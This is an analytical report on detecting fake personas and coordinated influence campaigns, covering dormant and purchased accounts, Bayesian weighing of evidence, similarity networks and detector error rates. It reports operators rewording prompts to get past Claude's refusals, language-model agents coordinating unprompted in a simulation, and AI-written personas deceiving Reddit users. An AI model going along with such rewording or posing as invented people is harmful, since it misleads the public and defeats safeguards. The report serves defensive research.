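According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one publication that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The network's own comments on social media drew few likes or replies. Follower counts are only an upper limit on readership, though,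 and nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles.

### Accounts that wait: PRISONBREAK

Operators can use accounts that already have a history instead of inventing one. Some create accounts and leave them dormant, while others buy accounts or take over ones that served another purpose. Fittarelli, Deibert and their co-authors at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a network of previously dormant X accounts, which they called PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

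*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert et al., 2025) examined 53 accounts, all opened between February and December 2023. Only about 0.5% of the network's posts dated from before January 2025, and all of those were reposts of other people's material. If the accounts had posted at a steady rate, about two thirds of their posts would have come before that date. In mid-2025, an investigator who checked only the joining dates would have seen accounts about two years old, which is unremarkable.

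A single account that becomes active after a year and a half of silence is not evidence of an influence operation. Fifty that do so in the same month to promote the same cause are much more suspicious, but part of their similarity can come from how researchers selected them. Linvill's team at Clemson picked out the first 37 accounts partly because they dated from 2023 and had almost all stayed silent until 2025. The accounts' email addresses, which were not among the team's selection criteria, provided further evidence. About half of the accounts had registered with addresses that appeared to share one domain, which did not match any common email service.

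The profile pictures were less useful. In 30 of the 53, the face was partly or completely hidden, and most of the pictures also appeared on the image-sharing site Pinterest. Fittarelli and colleagues consider the pictures a strong sign of invented personas when combined with the other evidence. On their own they would be weak evidence, since real Iranians who call for revolution have good reason to hide their faces.

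Tracing the earliest copy of a video worked better. In June 2025 several accounts implied that they had filmed neighbours chanting against Iran's leader. Fittarelli and colleagues found that unrelated accounts had posted the same footage almost a week earlier, and in two cases somebody had cropped and edited it. People do share other people's videos, but they have no innocent reason to present the scene as their own street.

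The account histories show that the accounts were coordinated, but not who ran them. To identify the operator, Fittarelli and colleagues relied mainly on a fabricated video of Israel's air strike on Evin Prison in Tehran. The network's oldest account posted it at 12:05 on 23 June 2025, while the strikes were reportedly still under way. This suggests that the operators knew of the attack in advance, although the researchers allowed that a professional team could conceivably have made the material quickly without notice. They concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, but they could not attribute the network conclusively and gave an American agency a "medium-high" likelihood.

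### The market for accounts

Others can buy accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, compares the average price of fake accounts in three online markets. In a separate test between September and November 2025, the researchers bought likes, comments, shares and views for their own posts and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, they checked how many of those accounts still existed.

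| Platform | Average price of a fake account, in euro cents | Engagement accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% |

At these prices, a thousand fake X accounts would cost about €13. The researchers also bought ready-to-use advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, which cost more than regular accounts.

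The seven removal rates average 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024 and the highest in the series. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher prices partly as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts harder to create. X does not fit that pattern neatly, because its accounts are among the cheapest even though it removes most of them. Buyers may be unwilling to pay more for accounts that will soon be removed.

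The accounts in the removal test mostly existed to inflate numbers, and few would pass for a person with a biography. Accounts that survive for years are more useful to someone building a persona, which may be one reason operators on X reuse old ones. An investigator can therefore conclude from a 2017 joining date only that somebody opened the account that year.

### A past made to order in Malaysia

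An operator can also manufacture an account's activity. In the case Anthropic tracks as GTG-84005, the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a platform for targeting Malaysian voters. The platform gave each of its more than 1,000 fake X accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using it for influence work.

The platform combined these accounts with census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies and targeted divisions over race, religion and royalty. Someone asked it for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's X account. Its operators also produced dossiers with false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, and the operators then negotiated blander wording so they could continue. The company's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic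 could not verify these figures.

The operation's other assets had much less history. The web address of its news site, "Malaysia Pulse", dated only from 10 May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had posted a single video. The site took real Malaysian reporting, had the model rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. It also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without naming the source.

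Operators can fill an account's history with ordinary activity to pass a check for gaps, so a steady history is now weaker evidence that a persona is genuine. Relationships with other people are harder to fake. An account that a real person has used for several years will often have birthday greetings, old arguments and photographs in which relatives with their own account histories have tagged the owner. An operator could build such relationships among its own accounts, but an investigator who followed them outwards would keep arriving at accounts from the same network.

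### Records a model cannot backdate

A record's reliability depends on who controls its date. A website's owner can put any date on an article, but a web archive dates its own copies, so a copy archived in 2019 shows that the page existed then.

| Record | Who controls the date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, website, article on the persona's own site | The operator | Almost everything |
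| Joining date of an account | The platform | Who has used the account since |
| Registration date of a web address | The registrar | Whether the address has changed hands |
| Copy in a web archive | The archive | Why a small site has no copy |
| Register of degrees, licences or companies | The university or the state | Whether the persona is the person listed |
| Old mention by an unconnected person or newspaper | Whoever published it | Whether it refers to a namesake |

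Language models have made the evidence in the first row almost effortless to fake. They have also made it easier to create new mentions elsewhere, as Godsin's 53 articles and the Iranian bylines show. An article in a real newspaper looks like independent confirmation, but if the persona submitted it, its publication shows only that the text was publishable. Mentions are better evidence when they predate the persona's campaign and someone else wrote them.

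Forged documents belong in the first row too. In a fraud that OpenAI named "False Witness", scammers who were probably in Cambodia posed as American lawyers and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association membership cards and attorney registration records. OpenAI found no evidence that any state had licensed the firms, and some of their street addresses did not seem to exist. This was a scam, not an influence operation, but investigators should check credentials the same way in both cases, by getting the record from the institution that keeps it rather than from the person whose claim is in doubt.

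A match in a register is not conclusive either, because operators can use a real person's credentials. The same scammers impersonated genuine lawyers, whose licences any search would have confirmed. An investigator can find out whether the account belongs to the real person by contacting them through an address the register or employer supplies.

Many genuine people would fail these checks. A refugee may have new accounts on every platform and a degree from a university whose records burned. A Kenyan analyst may have studied somewhere with no online catalogue, and a nineteen-year-old may have no work history. Others have deliberately removed traces of their past, for example to hide from a violent husband, and demanding that they prove who they are could put them in danger. The more likely a record would be to exist if the persona's claims were true, the more its absence counts against the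 persona. A doctorate from Bergen should be in the university's library, but most of what people do is not recorded in any library. If nothing else contradicts the persona, the accurate finding is that its history is unverified.

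## Combining the signals into a judgement

A genuine person could explain any one of Dana Whitlock's four oddities, but few genuine people would show all four. To judge them together, an investigator needs a likelihood ratio for each oddity and a base rate, the share of fake accounts in the population Dana comes from. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines the two. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

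odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a / (a + b).

### Dana's four oddities in one calculation

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 1 account in 200 is fake, so the odds before any evidence are 1:199. Suppose also that a location conflict is 5 times as common among fake personas as among genuine people, and that the ratios for timing, style and account history are 4, 3 and 6. If the four signals are independent, the investigator can multiply the ratios.

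| Evidence so far | Ratio | Odds that Dana is fake | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:199 | 0.5% |
| Location | 5 | 5:199 | 2.5% |
| Timing | 4 | 20:199 | 9% |
| Style | 3 | 60:199 | 23% |
| History | 6 | 360:199 | 64% |

The evidence multiplies the odds that an account is fake by 360, but only 1 account in 200 was fake to begin with, so an investigator who judged every account with this result to be fake would be wrong more than a third of the time. With the same evidence, the probability that an account is fake would be 95% if 1 account in 20 were fake and 15% if 1 in 2,000 were.

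The right base rate depends on how Dana came to the investigator's attention. It is low if she was one of thousands of people replying to a senator, and much higher if she used a rare hashtag that an operator had typed into ChatGPT, as in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. An investigator who raises the base rate because of the hashtag can't count the hashtag again as evidence.

The ratios are also uncertain because few researchers have measured how often such conflicts occur among genuine people, and small errors compound when the ratios are combined. The probability would be 10% if all four ratios were half as large and 90% if they were one and a half times as large.

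Comparisons that find no inconsistency also belong in the calculation. Suppose 30% of fake personas and 5% of genuine people have a conflicting account history, so a conflict has a likelihood ratio of 6. A clean history then has a ratio of 70% to 95%, or 0.74, which only slightly lowers the odds that the persona is fake. The more often operators produce clean histories, the closer that ratio gets to 1.

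### When two oddities have one cause

Oddities are often not independent. If a genuine Dana had moved to Rotterdam without updating her profile, she would photograph trams and post between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Dutch time, which is 2 a.m. to 10 a.m. in Ohio. Emigration explains both oddities, so they tend to occur together among genuine people.

Suppose that location and timing together have a ratio of 6 instead of 20. The total is then 6 × 3 × 6 = 108, which makes the odds 108:199 and lowers the probability that Dana is fake from 64% to 35%. Once the investigator knows about the location, the timing multiplies the odds by only 1.2. For each new oddity, the investigator needs to know how much more common it is among fakes than among genuine people, counting only those who already show the earlier oddities.

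A wrong link between accounts, as with the Dana Whitlocks of Columbus and Manchester, is a more damaging shared cause. Suppose that for 2% of the genuine people an investigator examines, the accounts belong to two people with the same name, and that such pairs show all four conflicts as often as fake personas do. The combined ratio would then fall from 360 to about 44, and the probability to 18%, even if the oddities were otherwise independent. More inconsistencies of the same kind would hardly help, since the ratio could never exceed 50, but better evidence for the link would.

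Investigators who see less of Dana's activity will also reach a lower probability. A moderator at X who never sees the tram on Instagram and doesn't read back as far as the Portuguese posts has only timing and style to go on. The ratios for those two signals multiply to 12, which gives a probability of about 6%. On that evidence, the moderator would be right to leave her alone.

### Why published accuracy does not carry over

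An investigator can treat a detection program's result as one more piece of evidence, but the program's published accuracy is easy to misread. With a reported precision of 86% and recall of 83%, Two Six Technologies' models would flag 830 of 1,000 fake accounts and about 135 genuine ones. The company's public summary does not give the share of fakes in the test data. If half the test accounts were fake, for example, the 135 would come from 1,000 genuine accounts, a false positive rate of 13.5%.

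If the same models were applied to 10,000 accounts, of which 1% were fake, they would flag 83 of the 100 fakes and about 1,340 of the 9,900 genuine accounts, so their precision would be about 6%. The models would be no worse at their task, because a flag would still be about six times as likely for a fake account as for a genuine one. That makes a flag as informative as Dana's account history. If the test data had contained fakes at their natural rate, the 86% figure would still hold.

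The choice of genuine accounts can also make a test too easy. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that randomly chosen users inflate the results of bot detectors, and recommends comparing bots with real people who post as often. It also recommends testing on later data and on other platforms, where detectors often fail.

### How a similarity network works

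So far the calculation has covered one persona. Coordination between accounts is easier to find by comparing many of them, and the usual tool is a similarity network. It takes five steps:

1. The researcher lists which accounts shared which items, such as links, hashtags or reposted messages, and how often. Call c_aj the number of times account a shared item j.
2. Each count gets a weight for rarity, because two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share a front-page story. With N accounts, of which n_j shared item j, the weighted count is x_aj = c_aj × ln(1 + N / n_j).
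3. For each pair of accounts, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of their weighted counts, which is 0 if they share no items and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions. Accounts become the nodes of a network, and the similarity becomes the weight of the edge between them.
4. The researcher removes edges below a threshold, and often removes accounts with few or weak connections as well.
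5. The clusters that remain are candidates, and a person reads the accounts in them.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 accounts shared one link and 4 shared another. The popular link gets a weight of 1.1 and the rare one 5.5. Two accounts that both shared the popular link, but each shared a different rare link, have a similarity of 0.04. If they instead shared the same rare link and different popular ones, their similarity is 0.96.

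### Two networks in the 2024 American election

For *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (2024), Minici, Cinus and colleagues collected 17.8 million election posts by 2.7 million X users from May to July 2024 and compared the users by the links they shared. The resulting network for May had about 2,000 accounts and 7,000 edges. The researchers then kept only accounts with very high eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts with strong ties to other high-scoring accounts, which left a dense group of 34.

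The researchers then read the profiles. Fifteen had the same sentence in their biographies, including the misspelling "clik", and two had identical profile and cover pictures. The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and six mock news sites, four of which were copies of one another and carried the channel's logo. When they looked for accounts with very similar links in June and July, the researchers found six more.

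The biographies are useful confirmation because the network was built from shared links alone. Real supporters might copy a slogan from one another, but they would have little reason to promote four identical sites under different names. The evidence for a common operator is therefore good. Minici and colleagues did not establish who the operator was, and the sites may have existed to make money from visitors.

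*Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) extended the method to three platforms. Its data for May and June 2024 covered 178,379 X accounts, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups. The researchers compared accounts across platforms by the links the accounts shared, because links work the same way everywhere. They compared wording only within each platform, because a Telegram chat and a Facebook post differ too much in form.

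For links, the researchers raised the thresholds for edges and accounts step by step until every remaining cluster had most of its possible edges. For wording, they required an average similarity of at least 0.95 between posts from the same day and kept the top 0.5% of accounts by centrality.

The largest cross-platform cluster connected X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts stayed mostly separate. The coordinated Telegram accounts, about 1% of those in the data, posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated sites. Cinus and colleagues interpret this as possible foreign interference. The pattern could also come from a community of enthusiasts who read the same sources, since the analysis contains no technical evidence about who ran the channels.

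In all, the researchers flagged 1.5% of the Telegram channels and 0.4% of the accounts on both X and Facebook. The Facebook result suggests that these figures are unreliable as base rates for influence operations. Of the 25 Facebook accounts flagged, 16 were flagged by the wording comparison, and all 16 belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that runs its pages openly. The method correctly found coordination, but the coordination wasn't deceptive because the company was posting the same text on its own pages.

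### Similarity that needs no plan

According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), viral trends and shared identity can make strangers act alike. Posting a lot can also make accounts look similar. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarity chance alone produces by shuffling which account shared which item, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same. In data from a Cuban operation, the typical similarity between two accounts after shuffling was about 0.2 when each had ten hashtag uses and above 0.9 when each had 500.

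A fixed similarity threshold flags people who are merely busy. Silva and colleagues describe two pairs of accounts from the Cuban data with the same similarity, about 0.74. A value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

They then combined the evidence from reposts, hashtags and links by multiplying the probabilities for each pair, and ranked each account by its ties to all the others. This worked better than relying on the strongest single tie. But the kinds of evidence overlap, as Dana's location and timing do, so the researchers do not treat the products as true probabilities.

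In tests on nine operations that platforms had identified, the method's average AUC was about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranked the accounts of one Venezuelan operation perfectly and did worse than guessing on one Iranian operation. The ranking included only accounts with enough activity, which excluded about half of the operation accounts and more than 96% of the others. As a result, nearly half of the accounts in the test belonged to operations, a far higher share than an investigator would find on a platform.

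The more basic problem is that software will find clusters almost anywhere. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, built networks for up to seven kinds of action in 26 known operations and searched each network for its densest group. In one set of tests, which allowed for each account's usual posting hours, the search found a group denser than chance would produce in 190 of 199 networks. Only 112 of those groups contained clearly more of the operation's accounts than a random group of the same size would. They conclude that a dense cluster is not by itself evidence of coordination. They also cite a study by Pantè and colleagues, which found that the evidence for cooperation between several states' operations disappeared once ordinary accounts were included for comparison.

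Iannucci and colleagues also calculated that, in theory, if a group coordinates equally strongly in M independent ways, the signal needed to detect it falls by a factor of √M, so four kinds of action would halve it. The gain in real data was smaller. The average pair of accounts overlapped in only 1.34 kinds of action, and combining kinds made an operation easy to detect only when one kind was already enough on its own.

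Comparing the subjects that accounts discuss, instead of the links they share, does not remove the ambiguity. Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, connected users of X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram who discussed the same stories, even if their posts had no links or words in common. These connections helped predict where a story would appear next. The researchers write that they cannot tell from their data whether the connected users were coordinating, shared an ideology or had seen the same news.

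### Networks that language models write

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested coordination signals on campaigns whose membership they knew. They took real messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran and added invented channels with posts written by a language model. They posted nothing on Telegram.

Matching identical text found copied posts perfectly but did no better than guessing on reworded ones. Matching posting times worked when channels posted within five minutes of each other, but not when they spread their posts over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better, finding every campaign whose channels each pushed the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each channel posted only one vague message a day, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious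 belonged to the campaign.

Catching 80% of the channels in the least conspicuous campaign meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the real channels. With ten campaign channels and about 195 real ones, that is 8 correct flags and about 32 false ones. The comparison of meaning wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A comparison of wording, tested during the war of June 2025, wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact rates mean little, but channels that relay the same agencies or official sources are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged.

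AI-run personas may also coordinate without anyone directing them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten had instructions to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The researchers varied only what the ten knew about one another.

| What the ten agents had | Share of their reposts that went to each other | Similarity of what they reposted |
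|---|---|---|
| A common goal | 82% | 0.28 |
| A common goal and the names of their teammates | 96% | 0.31 |
| The same, plus regular joint planning | 94% | 0.35 |

Learning their teammates' names thus brought the agents most of the way to behaving like agents that planned together. Ordinary agents had a similarity of 0.11, so the ten stood out in every setting. If real operators' agents behave this way, a similarity network could expose them even if no person had told them to repost one another.

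The simulation was small, with three runs for each setting, and simulated agents are more alike than people. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model play 100 of their Telegram channels, the simulated ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for coordination than the real ones, and every detector failed. Some simulated channels picked up a campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detectors flagged several of these as part of the campaign. An investigator could make the same mistake with real people whom a campaign has persuaded.

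### "Tech and Tariffs"

OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning by hand in its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which also covered the data-centre campaign. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users asked for short comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The posts appeared on X under accounts that seemed to be fake.

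OpenAI was also watching a second cluster on X. From late 2025, these accounts had been posting variations of a false claim that their ChatGPT data had been exposed and their lives harmed. OpenAI's models had not written those posts, so its own logs could not connect the two clusters. Investigators had to rely on public behaviour:

- Accounts in the second cluster reposted a message that a user in the first had generated with ChatGPT.
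- Accounts from both clusters quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked everyone who had quoted it and judged that all of them looked fake.
- The accounts that quoted it all dated from late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers.

The check on the quotations is the most useful evidence, because two clusters quoting the post on the same day would mean little if dozens of genuine users had also quoted it. Creation dates are weaker evidence, since many people join X in any quarter. X also suspended all the accounts that quoted the post, without relying on OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI concluded that the two clusters were probably one network.

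An account that posted the Trump cartoon had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had earlier appeared on accounts from another Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line". OpenAI called this insufficient to establish a connection. Anyone can copy a picture that is already on X, so the overlap has a low likelihood ratio.

OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, although their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. It placed the activity in Category One on the Breakout Scale. Readers have good reason to ask for more evidence because OpenAI was judging accounts that attacked its own product, and some real customers do worry about their data. OpenAI partly supplied that evidence by checking who else had quoted the post.

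### Four verdicts

"Fake", "bot", "coordinated" and "Chinese" are separate claims, and each needs different evidence. The standard of proof should generally rise from the top of this table to the bottom, because the lower claims have more innocent explanations to rule out and do more damage if they are wrong.

| Verdict | What it claims | Evidence that can support it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
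| Inauthentic | The persona is not who it claims to be | A conflict that no plausible honest explanation fits | Dr Manuel Godsin, whose photograph had appeared years earlier on a law student's profile |
| Automated | Software decides what the persona posts, or when | Prompts, program code, or round-the-clock replies that no person could keep up | The 100-persona service that used Claude |
| Coordinated | Seemingly separate accounts share an operator or a plan | Shared infrastructure, or rare items and timing that news and chance do not explain | LKM's websites, which ran on one installation and published within three minutes of each other |
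| Attributed | A named sponsor directed or paid for the activity | Payments, contracts, internal documents or seized software | Meliorator, which US authorities tied to RT and the Federal Security Service |

Coordination, deception, automation and attribution need separate judgements, because one does not imply the others. The Young Turks' pages are coordinated but authentic, and an account that posts train delays can be automated without deceiving anyone. Meta attributed the network of 35 accounts to people in Iran without showing that software ran it.

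Good investigators conclude only what their evidence supports. In *PromptPasta*, Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes accounts that used generative AI and praised Donald Trump's officials. Alethea called the network inauthentic and coordinated because accounts were created in batches, reused profile pictures and posted identical replies, but it did not link the network to any particular actor or foreign government. In the case of the International Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think tank, OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it did not name a sponsor.

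At 35%, or even 64%, Dana does not meet the standard for the first verdict.

### What an investigator should disclose

A reader can check a verdict only if the report supplies the parts of the calculation. A useful report would include:

- how the accounts came to the investigator's attention, and how many others the investigator examined and cleared;
- the evidence that links each persona's accounts, separately from the inconsistencies between them;
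- the comparisons that found nothing wrong, as well as those that did;
- the assumed base rate, and the result if it were ten times lower;
- which signals could share a cause;
- for software, the mix of accounts in the test data, the threshold, and how the method allows for chance, since Iannucci and colleagues found that this last choice changed most of their results;
- the verdict for each account, because one network can contain fake personas, hired staff and real sympathisers;
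- any interest the investigator has in the outcome.

Words such as "likely" need a definition too. The American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. On that scale, even the higher estimate for Dana is only "likely", and a headline would probably omit that qualifier.

Publishing some details could help operators or expose private people. An investigator can share those details with another platform or an independent researcher and publish the rest.

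### Accusing a real person or waiting

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on what happens after a mistake. Let F be the harm of acting against a genuine person and W the harm of leaving a fake persona alone. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if the probability that the persona is fake is above

F / (F + W)

If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a delay, the threshold is 90%, so an estimate of 64% is not enough. For a milder step, such as asking Dana to confirm a phone number, F might be half of W. The threshold would then be 33%, so even the estimate of 35% would just justify the request. F would be higher for exiles or abuse survivors, for whom such a request can be dangerous.

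Delay in acting on the network that Minici and colleagues found gave its mock sites time to spread. By 1 July 2024, more than 500 accounts had shared the sites, far more than the 40 in the network, and users later shared them about 1,000 times a day. Around three quarters of the network's accounts were still active on 25 October, less than two weeks before the election. Nobody measured whether the sites changed any votes. By contrast, most posts in "Tech and Tariffs" drew little or no reaction, so a few more weeks of checking would have done very little harm.

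False accusations harm innocent people, such as the user in Gaza whom the Israeli government denounced because of X's label. A platform that suspended everyone flagged in the example with 1% fakes would remove about 16 genuine people for each fake persona. If the errors clustered as they did in the Telegram tests, the platform would also silence some political communities more than others, and people in the most affected communities would have reason to see the campaign against manipulation as aimed at them.

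Waiting is most useful when it gives the investigator time for a strong check that does not depend on the earlier ones. In the made-up figures for Ohio's register of nurses, an invented nurse was 19 times as likely as a genuine one to be missing from it. If Dana's name were missing, the estimate of 35% would rise to 91%, just above the threshold for an accusation. If the register listed her, it would fall to about 3%.

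## How much goes undetected

The estimate that Dana Whitlock is fake rests on a guess that 1 account in 200 is fake. Takedown reports are a poor source for a better figure because they describe only the operations that investigators caught. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that lists of removed accounts are incomplete and biased towards what platforms can already detect. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse.

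### Two situations behind the same reports

Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators expose 35 operations in a year, 30 with careless personas and 5 with coherent ones. Two very different situations could produce that result.

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Careless operations running | 60 | 50 |
| Share of those caught | 50% | 60% |
| Coherent operations running | 10 | 50 |
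| Share of those caught | 50% | 10% |
| Caught | 30 careless, 5 coherent | 30 careless, 5 coherent |
| Missed | 30 careless, 5 coherent | 20 careless, 45 coherent |

Published reports would look the same whether few operators had learned to keep personas consistent across platforms, or half had and most of that half went undetected. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what share of the consistent operations get caught, which can't be calculated from caught operations alone.

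Ecologists have a partial solution, which they use to count fish in a lake. If two teams search independently and find n₁ and n₂ operations, with m in common, the total is roughly

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a platform finds 20 operations, an AI company finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 (20 × 15 ÷ 6). Together they have found 29, so about 21 remain undetected. The formula assumes that the two teams find operations independently. In practice, both find careless operations more easily, and they pass each other leads. Both increase the overlap, so the estimate would be too low.

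### How the operations of 2026 came to light

Companies sometimes state what led them to an operation. Seven cases from 2026 have a published starting point.

| Operation | Published by | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| "No Bell", with the invented Dr Godsin | OpenAI | Lead from Meta |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, Meta | AI-generated social media posts; OpenAI then told Meta |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | OpenAI | The operator's own prompts |
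| Iranian network of 35 accounts | Meta | Internal investigation |
| Kenyan operator of the fifty-post batches | Anthropic | Lead from OpenAI |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner |
| LKM's fake news sites | Anthropic | Existing work on influence operations in the region |

None of the seven cases is known to have begun with someone noticing an inconsistency in a persona. Three began with a tip from another organisation. Persona checks came later and mostly confirmed a suspicion. OpenAI already had Meta's lead when it looked for Godsin's doctorate, and it was already following the Burke Institute's promotional posts when it found that the articles were copies.

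Seven cases is a small sample, and some of the starting points are vague. An "internal investigation" may have started with an account whose location looked wrong, and a tip may have come from someone who noticed an inconsistency. OpenAI published no starting point for "Trolling Stone", "Fish Food" or the two Chinese campaigns about American technology. Inconsistency clearly came first when X introduced its location panel, but most of the accounts exposed that way seem to have been run for money.

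An inconsistency can also go unnoticed for a long time. X showed that Ervin B. Hoskins, the supposed American freelancer in "Bogus Bylines", had connected through a West Asian Android app, and Instagram placed his account in Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Even so, the operation kept placing articles until October 2026.

The table also over-represents operators who made the mistake of using American AI. AI companies can catch only the people who use their products, and in several cases the operators typed plans, staff reports or a manager's instructions into an American chatbot. OpenAI calls it ironic that Chinese operators used American AI to attack American AI, instead of the locally run models that Chinese strategy favours.

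### What operators wrote about their own aims

The work reports from "Data Center Bandwagon", the Chinese campaign against American data centres, are among the few documents that show what operators were trying to achieve. According to OpenAI, the stated objectives included building credible accounts, attracting a wider audience with appealing content, and keeping the accounts active for a long time by anticipating how platforms would enforce their rules. The staff had studied Facebook closely and planned to test topics and formats repeatedly.

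These documents show that at least one commercial team saw persona inconsistency as a problem to solve, but not that the team solved it. Most of the campaign's known posts drew little or no reaction. However, OpenAI could match only some of the team's output to public accounts, and any accounts that did become persistent and credible would be the most likely to be missing from its count.

### AI accounts on a Reddit forum

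The best evidence on undetected personas comes from tests in which somebody knew which personas were fake. The largest such test on unsuspecting people took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies that language models had written under invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

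The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, put the success rate at 18% for personalised replies and 17% for generic ones, against about 3% for human commenters. The draft also reported that no forum user had raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The team decided not to publish after protests, so the comparison with human commenters never went through peer review.

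The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators in March 2025. The moderators told users on 26 April, listing 13 accounts and noting that Reddit had already removed others. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, later said that the company had detected many of the accounts. Readers apparently caught none of them, and would have found it hard to do so. Someone who reads a single thread sees one comment from each account and has nothing to compare it with, and the personas had no accounts on other platforms.

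The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had used invented trauma to persuade people. The researchers answered that asking permission would have ruined the experiment and that the public needed to know the risk. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher.

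### "LLMs Among Us" on Mastodon

An earlier test avoided the ethical problem by telling people that bots were present. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner of the University of Notre Dame set up a private server running Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. They invited 36 people to discuss politics there with accounts run by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. Each model played ten personas. After each of three four-day rounds, the participants judged which accounts were human.

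Participants were right 42% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The choice of persona affected their judgement much more than the choice of model. Two of the most convincing personas were women who posted political opinions, and the researchers had described both as organised and strategic.

The models are now three years old, and the group was small. People who know that bots are present may also suspect real people more readily, which would lower their score without making the bots more convincing. The personas had four days of history on a single site, so participants could judge only their writing and opinions. Neither this test nor the one on Reddit measured how well a trained investigator with access to several platforms would detect such personas.

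### TeleTwin, BotSim and the limits of simulation

Simulations let researchers plant an operation without deceiving anybody. In the TeleTwin tests on real Telegram data, each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus its share of the campaign. The table gives each detector's AUC for a campaign that suits it and for one that does not.

| What the detector compares | Favourable campaign | Unfavourable campaign |
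|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (distinctive claims) | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague post a day) |

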